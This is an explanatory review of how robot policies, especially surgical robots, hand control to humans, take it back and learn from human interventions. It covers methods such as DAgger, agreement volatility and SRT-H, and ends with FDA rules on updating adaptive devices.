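A warning is useful only if someone can fix the problem. *Predictable Before Action, Resistant to Correction* (Soddy and colleagues, 2026) examines this issue in general-purpose robot policies. According to *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Soddy's group could predict a policy's failures early, but none of the four corrections they tried reliably improved its success.

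Shen and colleagues had more success with a supervisor that could take over the arm. A general vision-language model, GPT-6 Astra, watched a robot policy work in simulated kitchens. If the robot stopped making progress, the supervisor first reworded its instruction. If that failed, the supervisor briefly moved the arm itself and then gave control back to the policy. The success rate across 200 scenes rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. The supervised robot completed 37 of the 85 scenes in which the policy had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 that the policy had completed alone.

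Those 11 failures all involved an intervention, but the interventions may not have caused them, because the policy also failed on the same scenes when the researchers reran it without a supervisor. Three of the failures still show how a correction can go wrong. The supervisor tried to grasp an object and missed, and its software then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second attempt.

Recovering from errors was harder than detecting them. In 35 cases, the supervisor first intervened directly after a recorded error. The robot then completed the affected part of the task in 20 cases and failed in 13, and the outcome of the other two was unclear. The robot completed 19 of the 31 scenes in which the supervisor only reworded the instruction, and 20 of the 65 in which the supervisor moved the arm. This doesn't show that takeovers work less well, because the supervisor kept them for harder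 problems. But some failures need only a clearer instruction, which a surgeon could give by voice while the robot keeps hold of the tissue.

The better a robot is, the less it gains from being interrupted. Let b be the share of tasks it completes alone and s the share of its failures that intervention rescues. For supervision to break even, the robot must still complete at least this share of the tasks that it would have completed alone:

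r = 1 − s × (1 − b) / b

If supervision rescues 43.5% of failures, as it did here, it improves the overall success rate of a robot that succeeds half the time only if it spoils fewer than 43.5% of the robot's successes. For a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, that limit falls to 2.3%. Surgeons should rescue more failures than a language model does, but a clumsy handover could still spoil an operation that was going well, and a good robot has many more of those.

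Two suturing systems from the University of California, Berkeley, placed more stitches with a little human help. STITCH (2024) used a dVRK to close a wound in a phantom, passing the needle between its instruments and managing the thread. Over 15 trials, it placed an average of 2.93 stitches without help and 4.47 with help. Its successor, STITCH 2.0 (2025), averaged 4.87 stitches without help and closed 74.4% of the wound. When the researchers allowed two interventions, it placed all six stitches and closed the wound completely.

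Reporting both figures separates the robot's own skill from the person's contribution. It also shows that a person can often fix one problem, such as a tangled thread, and leave the rest of the work to the robot. The figures measure how much help the robot needed, but not whether it could tell when it needed help.

### Giving control back

In the first Utah study, a robot that asked for help one minute into a five-minute task would occupy the surgeon for the remaining four. If it could resume after the difficult part, it might need the surgeon for only thirty seconds. In *Agreement Volatility*, Thompson and colleagues tested a robot that decides both when to hand over control and when to resume.

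The robot again used an ensemble, but with a different measure. *Agreement volatility* is the gradient of the ensemble's disagreement with respect to its input, or how quickly the disagreement would change if the tissue's measured shape changed slightly. Thompson and colleagues call it a second-order metric because it measures change in disagreement, which is itself a measure of spread.

An example with one input shows the difference. Suppose two models predict how far to lift a flap from its width w in centimetres. Their disagreement, as a variance, is the square of half the gap between their predictions. If the gap is 4 mm at every width, the disagreement is always 4 mm² and its gradient is zero. Now suppose that another two models agree at a width of 3 cm and drift apart by 4 mm for each further centimetre. Their disagreement D and its gradient are

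D(w) = 4(w − 3)²

dD/dw = 8(w − 3)

At 4 cm, this disagreement is also 4 mm², so a robot that considered only the size of the disagreement would treat the two pairs alike. But the gradient of the second pair is 8 mm² per centimetre. If the flap is really 4.25 cm wide, the second pair's disagreement rises to 6.25 mm², while the first pair's stays at 4 mm². The second pair is at the edge of the region where its models agree, and a small camera error or tissue slip could move it further out.

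The gradient can also be misleading, because it is zero wherever the models' disagreement is equally large in every direction. The size of the disagreement would still reveal the problem there, but neither measure detects an error that all the models share.

The networks that handle the tissue take a point cloud as input, so the calculation gives a gradient for each point on the surface. Each gradient has three components, one for each axis along which the point could move. If the components are 3, 4 and 0, the gradient's length is 5, by Pythagoras' theorem. Neural-network software can calculate the gradients for all the points together by working backwards through the networks from the disagreement to the inputs.

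A classifier uses the measure to decide whether the robot or the person should have control. It can pass control to the person when the situation looks unreliable and return it once the person has brought the tissue into a shape the robot can handle.

Colouring each point by its gradient produces a map of where the uncertainty comes from. If one fold at the edge of the flap is bright and the rest is dark, the models' agreement depends mainly on that fold. A surgeon called in to help could look there first, which might shorten the slowest part of the handover. But the map shows only what affects the networks. A band of scar tissue behind the flap is not in the point cloud, so the map can't show it, even if it is what keeps the flap from moving.

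Thompson and colleagues tested the method on a physical dVRK handling soft tissue. Agreement volatility improved the system's success rate, and the robot relied on human intervention 10% less than with a version that used only variance. If that is a relative reduction, 20 interventions would become 18. This modest reduction comes from comparing two measures of when to hand over control, so it doesn't include all the benefits to a surgeon of a robot that can resume.

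If the robot hands control to the surgeon and takes it back at the same threshold, small fluctuations in its uncertainty score can switch control back and forth several times in a few seconds. A common engineering solution is to use two thresholds. For example, the robot might hand over when the score rises above 0.6 and offer to resume only when the score has stayed below 0.4 for several seconds.

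The surgeon may also return control in a state that the policy has never encountered. In five of Shen and colleagues' failed recoveries, the policy could not find or select its target after the supervisor returned control. Similarly, in Yee and colleagues' one failed operation on a live rabbit, a joint limit stopped the robot at handover.

The surgeon may also have changed something the policy depends on. If the surgeon has regripped the flap or cut part of it away, the grip point and target shape that DeformerNet relies on are out of date. The networks might still agree closely on how to reach a target that the surgeon has abandoned. Even when uncertainty is low, someone has to check that the robot is using the current grip point and target shape.

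The surgeon should probably confirm each return of control to the robot, because otherwise an instrument could start to move by itself while the surgeon was still working next to it. But the robot's offer to resume is also an automated recommendation, and a tired surgeon with other patients waiting has strong reasons to accept it. In the incision experiment, surgeons accepted most of the wrong recommendations.

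## Learning from the surgeon's interventions

A console can record everything a surgeon does after taking over from a robot. Each recording is a demonstration that starts from a situation the robot could not handle, so it covers a gap in the robot's training. A robot retrained on these recordings may need less help with similar cases. Researchers were working on this kind of learning before anyone applied it to surgery, because policies that only copy demonstrations tend to fail on long tasks.

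### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy makes a wrong movement in one step out of 1,000 while the robot is in situations like those in the demonstrations. If the surgeon never slipped during the demonstrations, the policy has no example of how to recover from a slip. In the worst case, one wrong movement takes the robot into unfamiliar situations, where every later movement is wrong too.

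Let ε be the chance of a first error at each step and T the number of steps. An error at the first step can spoil all T steps, an error at the next can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

This limit grows roughly with the square of T. With ε = 0.001, the limit is about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. If the robot could recover immediately from each error, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2. Thompson and colleagues call the resulting behaviour unacceptable in surgical robotics and cite it as a reason to let people intervene.

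In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* describes its three repeated steps in the context of language-model agents. The current policy runs, an expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches, and the policy trains on those answers together with all the earlier data. If an instrument drifts 3 mm to the left of a planned cut, the expert labels that position with a movement back to the right, so the next version of the policy has an example of how to recover.

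Under two conditions, the expected cost of the errors grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The retrained policy must have a low error rate ε in the states that it reaches by itself, which takes enough rounds of labelling and a policy flexible enough to fit all the labels. It must also be possible to put mistakes right. If an expert who took over after any single mistake could keep the extra cost below a fixed amount u, the total extra cost is at most about

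u × T × ε

With u = 3, ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the limit is 0.6. But if a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the limit again grows with the square of T. For a poor grasp on a flap, u is small because a surgeon can let go and try again, but it is very large for a cut through the wrong duct. DAgger is therefore most useful in surgery where errors are reversible, and a robot needs some other protection against irreversible ones.

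### Who decides when the expert steps in

Basic DAgger is unsuitable for an operating theatre. The policy keeps control while the expert labels states with the correct actions, so the robot still carries out its mistakes. Experts also find it hard to give the right movement for an instrument they aren't controlling.

Later methods let the expert decide when to take control. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, a person watches the robot, takes over whenever it seems necessary, and then hands back control. The policy trains on the stretches when the person was in control. This approach is called human gating, and it requires the person to watch all the time.

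Robot gating dates back to at least 2009, when Chernova and Veloso described a robot that judged whether to ask for help by its distance from the nearest training example. EnsembleDAgger, from 2019, used disagreement among an ensemble of models, as the Utah robot later did. ThriftyDAgger, published in 2021 by a group that included Daniel Brown, separated novelty from risk, so a robot could ask for help in a familiar situation where it was likely to fail. It also kept requests within a limit the user chose. LazyDAgger, a related method from the same group, aimed to reduce how often control switched between the robot and the human.

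All these robot-gated methods require someone to choose a threshold or a rate of requests, and that choice can become wrong as the policy improves during training.

### Learning when to ask

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) replaces uncertainty with a direct prediction of whether the expert would step in. In the first two runs, the expert watches and takes over at will. From recordings of these runs, a network learns to give a score of −1 to the expert's movement in each state, and +1 to the movement the current policy would make there if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. As the policy learns to copy the expert, fewer of its movements differ by that much, and the scores fall.

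Another part of the training passes a fraction of each score back to the previous step. If the fraction is 0.9, a score of 1 becomes 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier, so the score can rise before the mistake happens. Without this part, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

The robot asks for help when the current state's score is in the top 5% of scores for states it has visited on its own. The expert then takes over until the robot's proposed movement is close enough to the expert's. Cai and colleagues report that the robot asked for help less often as its policy improved. But the threshold is defined so that about 5% of the recorded states will lie above it, however good the policy becomes. The score is therefore better for finding where help would be most useful than for showing that the robot no longer needs it.

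The experiments used a driving simulator and a simulated grid of rooms joined by doors, with well-trained policies as the experts instead of people. The comparison included Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), a newer human-gated method.

| Method | Who decides | Success, driving | Success, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | No interventions | 33% | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 61% | 20% |
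| PVP | Expert | 62% | 34% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 58% | 42% |
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | Robot | 82% | 63% |
| The expert | | 84% | 78% |

Each method could involve the expert for up to 2,000 steps. Every step the expert spent watching counted towards that limit in the human-gated methods, but only steps with the expert in control counted in the robot-gated ones. As a result, in the driving task the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism collected 7,700 steps of experience and HG-DAgger only 2,000. This way of counting is fair if nobody has to watch the robot between requests, but surgical robots are still far from being able to operate unwatched. The comparison with the other robot-gated methods doesn't have this problem, and the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism's advantage over them was about as large.

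Two illustrated drives show how uncertainty can differ from an expert's judgement. In the first, with an inexperienced policy, the car in front turned sharply and the expert intervened, but a robot that relied on disagreement among the policies would have missed the danger. In the second, with a proficient policy, disagreement passed its limit on a bend that the policy could handle, which would have caused a false alarm. On a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock, ThriftyDAgger kept asking for help along the whole row of obstacles, including in places it had often visited, while the new method asked only close to the obstacles.

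The requested demonstrations were also good training data. Cai and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch on those demonstrations alone, and it did almost as well as one trained on demonstrations collected with PVP under continuous supervision.

The method assumes that the expert acts correctly and that a difference from the expert is a sign of trouble, but neither is certain with surgeons. If the robot would pass a vessel on the left and the surgeon passes it on the right, the score counts the robot's choice as an error, even if both routes are safe. The experiments also involved no people, so they don't show how well the score could be learned from interventions that come late or vary from day to day.

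### Acting, asking a question or requesting a lesson

A robot that can't complete a task may lack the skill, or it may not know what the person wants. Only a lack of skill calls for a demonstration. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that tries to distinguish the two cases.

The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of movements. A world model predicts what the cameras would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes each result, such as "the robot puts the block in the right-hand hole". The system merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". A vision-language model then estimates how likely each option is to match the instruction, and conformal prediction sets a cut-off intended to keep all the correct options in at least 85% of cases.

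If one proposed result is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the person a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to intervene and records the correction for training.

Vision-language models tend to be overconfident, so the system first has the model list the instruction's possible meanings and the probability of each. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the person's dominant hand, and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. If the model estimates an 80% chance that the person is right-handed, the right-hand hole gets 80% and "none of the above" gets 20%. With a cut-off of 15%, the robot would ask for help. If the model ignored the possibility that the person is left-handed, the robot would put the block in the right-hand hole without asking.

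Yuan and colleagues tested a real robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins. They ran 20 trials of each version with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones.

| System | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| With an uncalibrated model choosing among proposals | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| With calibration and questions | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
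| The same, after learning from interventions | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Original policy, after learning with EnsembleDAgger | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Original policy, after learning with HG-DAgger | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The system ended well ahead of EnsembleDAgger and HG-DAgger, but most of its advantage came before it learned from interventions. Choosing among proposals and asking questions raised the total from 14 to 30 successes out of 40, and learning from interventions added four more. Learning added four successes with EnsembleDAgger and seven with HG-DAgger, both of which started much lower.

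The new system needed less of the person's time. A person was in control for 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under EnsembleDAgger. In a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the shares were 5%, 6% and 26%. Each question counts as a single step of intervention in these figures, which probably understates the effort of reading and answering it.

Learning from interventions also changed how the robot failed. Before learning, it correctly asked for help in six of the 40 cup trials, asked unnecessarily in one, and failed without asking in three. After learning, it never asked for help and failed in six. If a person had completed every task the robot asked for help with, 37 trials would have succeeded before learning and 34 after. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a surgical team that counted only the robot's own successes would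 have recorded an improvement and could have overlooked the increase in failures where the robot didn't ask for help.

The 85% target also assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them are correct, which is harder to achieve for tissue that stretches and bleeds than for a cup and two bins.

### Corrections in gallbladder surgery

The best-known surgical robot to learn from corrections is the Johns Hopkins system that clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight ex vivo pig gallbladders. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen et al., 2025) divides this part of the operation into 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and the return movements between them. Errors compound across tasks as well as steps, so a robot that completed each task 95% of the time would complete all 17 only 42% of the time. It therefore has to be able to recover from mistakes.

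SRT-H has a planner that generates instructions in words and a second policy that turns them into movements. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner processes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds. It outputs the next task, a possible correction such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag indicating whether a correction is needed. The movement policy follows the correction if the flag is on and the task instruction otherwise.

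*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident recorded about 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries on tissue from 34 pigs. For each recovery, they deliberately put an instrument in a bad position, as if the robot had missed a grasp or misaligned the gripper, and then showed how to complete the task from there. The recovery paths varied much more than the standard ones.

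Staged recoveries give a policy examples away from the ideal path without letting an untrained robot operate on the tissue, but the demonstrators have to guess which mistakes the robot will make. DAgger instead collects mistakes from the robot's own attempts. Kim's group used a form of DAgger to fine-tune the planner on language corrections while the system ran. An earlier study of household tasks, *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), shows why this fine-tuning can matter. Its planner had also trained on data that included corrections, but it rarely issued any until the researchers fine-tuned it on people's spoken feedback.

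SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight organs without a person taking over the instruments, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation with Zero Help from Humans*. In one case, the clip applier was about to enclose both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one. On recorded data, the planner was 95% accurate at detecting when a correction was needed but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong choice matters less when the planner can choose again three seconds later, as long as the movement in between does no harm.

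The robot's six corrections per procedure show that it used what it had learned about recovery, but some of those errors might have resolved on their own. To measure what each part of the system contributed, the researchers tested versions of the robot without corrective instructions, without the language fine-tuning, and without the division into planner and movement policy. *SRT-H* reports that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from poor positions. The robot succeeded in all eight trials, but that result is also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 69%.

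The robot never had to judge whether a case was too difficult for it. People had already dissected the tissue to expose the duct and artery. The group had also excluded about 10% of the specimens collected for the dataset because the two tubes crossed or branched abnormally, and a robot most needs to call a surgeon in such cases.

Verbal corrections can help only when the robot knows how to carry them out. In *SutureBot* (2025), a test of autonomous suturing, a person gave the instructions in place of the learned planner, and the results were about the same. This suggests that better instructions would have helped little. Such a robot probably needs a surgeon to take hold of the instruments and show it the movement.

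### How much of the loop exists in surgery

In a complete learning loop, the robot asks for help, trains on the help it gets, and is then tested to measure how much that training improved it.

| System | Setting | Who starts a correction | Does the robot train on it? | Was the gain measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah tissue robot | Ex vivo chicken and beef | The robot asks | No | No |
| SRT-H | Ex vivo pig gallbladders | The person recording or supervising | Yes | Yes, by removing parts of the system |
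| *SurgeCount* | Counting surgical sponges | The operator | Yes | Not separately |
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | Simulated driving and rooms | The robot asks | Yes | Yes, with a trained policy as the expert |
| *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* | Cups, blocks and a simulated peg | The robot asks | Yes | Yes |

None of the three surgical systems has all three parts. *SurgeCount* (2026) comes close to ordinary DAgger. When its robot began to fail, an operator steered it back to a position it could continue from, and the group fine-tuned the policy on these corrections. They discarded the robot's failing movements, which it would otherwise have learned to repeat. But every method in their comparison used the same corrections, so the results don't show how much the corrections helped.

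Thompson and colleagues mention only that a robot could use interventions to keep improving its policy and its model of the world. Their system seems well suited to this, because DeformerNet learns from movements paired with the shapes they produce, and each movement a surgeon makes while holding a flap supplies another pair. The example would be valid even if the surgeon chose the movement poorly, and it would come from real tissue. Such examples could help the Utah robot with unfamiliar shapes. They would help less with its other failures, because DeformerNet doesn't choose where to grip, and a fold needs two different movements in sequence.

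### What interventions leave out

Interventions are a biased sample of surgery. Suppose difficult moments make up 2% of an operation, and a team adds 200 recordings of them to 1,000 recordings of routine work. Difficult moments now make up 17% of the training data. A policy trained on this data may make recovery movements when nothing is wrong, such as letting go of a flap it holds well. Giving each new recording about a tenth of the usual weight would restore the 2% share but remove much of the reason for collecting them.

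If the robot asks for help only when it is uncertain, surgeons correct only the mistakes it was uncertain about. A confident mistake goes uncorrected unless someone notices it, and retraining the robot on its successes may make it more confident. A team could reduce this problem by reviewing recordings of operations in which the robot did not ask for help, and by having surgeons check a random sample of its movements.

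Surgeons' feedback can also be wrong. In the experiment where 19 surgeons judged an AI system's suggested incisions, they accepted 43 wrong suggestions and about 123 correct ones. If a robot had trained on those approvals, about a quarter of its examples of good cuts would have been bad. The ALISS project plans to train its robot on surgeons' answers to proposed cuts, so it will need a way to check those answers.

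Surgeons also work differently from one another. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* notes that teams adapt to a surgeon's style, and that scrub nurses anticipate each surgeon differently. A robot that trains on everyone's interventions may learn an average that suits no surgeon, or switch between styles in the middle of a task. SRT-H largely avoided this problem because one person recorded about 94% of its demonstrations. A hospital can't do the same if corrections come from whichever surgeon responds to the robot's request for help. It could train a separate adjustment for each surgeon, but this would divide an already small set of interventions into smaller ones.

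### Old skills and old thresholds

Retraining can also damage skills the robot already has. A network uses the same weights for many situations, so changing them to fit an inflamed gallbladder can change the robot's movements on a healthy one. Yuan and colleagues saw this kind of loss in the block task. The original policy could use either of two holes, but after learning from interventions collected with HG-DAgger or EnsembleDAgger, it failed or lost some of that variety.

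Their own system leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a small network to correct its movements. Another network decides when to apply the corrections. To keep the original behaviour available, the system applies them to only half of the proposed movements. *Compliant Residual DAgger* uses a similar design for tasks that involve contact and force. A person gently pushes the robot while it continues to work, and a second policy learns the adjustment. Success rose by over 60% on flipping a book and assembling a belt, and the method did better than retraining from scratch or fine-tuning the whole policy. Gentle pushes might suit a surgeon who wants to shift a grasp by a few millimetres without taking over completely.

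Even a successful update can make the robot's threshold for asking useless. The Utah robot asks for help unless disagreement falls by a set amount after the first movement. If retraining makes the five networks agree more, their disagreement may start too low to fall by that much, and the robot will ask every time even though it has improved. A robot that instead asks when disagreement rises above a set level might never ask after the same retraining.

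Conformal guarantees also stop holding, because the calibration runs came from the old policy. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalibrate their system after each round of learning. After each update, a surgical robot would need a new set of calibration runs, and hundreds of new failures to show that the miss rate is still low. A hospital that updated its robot every month could spend most of its effort on testing.

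Simulation might take over some of that work. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses a world model to generate video of what a surgical policy would do. In nine trials covering three gallbladder tasks, SRT-H policies had almost the same success rate in the generated video as on a real dVRK. A team could use such a simulator to reject a bad update before the robot uses it on tissue. But an updated policy may reach situations that were not in the world model's training data, and nine trials are far too few to set a threshold for asking for help.

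### Permission to change

A medical device that changes after approval also raises a legal problem. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI in devices then on the market was "locked", meaning it could not change over time. The review *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says regulators did not design the existing frameworks for autonomous systems that keep adapting.

In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to approve future changes to a device in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application for the device, and the maker can then introduce the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA's current final guidance for devices that use AI, recommends that a plan describe the changes,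 explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. The guidance covers all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance, De Novo classification and premarket approval.

In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA divided the methods section of a plan into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. These headings match the problems of learning from interventions quite closely. A plan for a robot that pulls a suture thread taut might cover retraining on corrections from named hospitals, with the same cameras and instruments. The maker could also specify how it will balance routine and difficult cases, which old skills each new version must keep, how many new runs it will use to set the threshold for asking for help, and when it will return to the previous version.

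A plan that let the robot learn from whatever surgeons do would probably be too vague. According to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), which discusses the December 2024 version, the FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each described specifically. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. Moving from pulling thread to cutting tissue would almost certainly be one of them. Such a plan also suits occasional, tested updates much better than policy changes during an operation, when there is no time to validate the new version.

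*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports research showing that most manufacturers of devices with AI features don't use these plans. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists robotically assisted surgical devices as a topic for proposed guidance. For now, a maker that wanted to retrain a surgical robot on surgeons' interventions would have to work out with the agency how much evidence each update needs.
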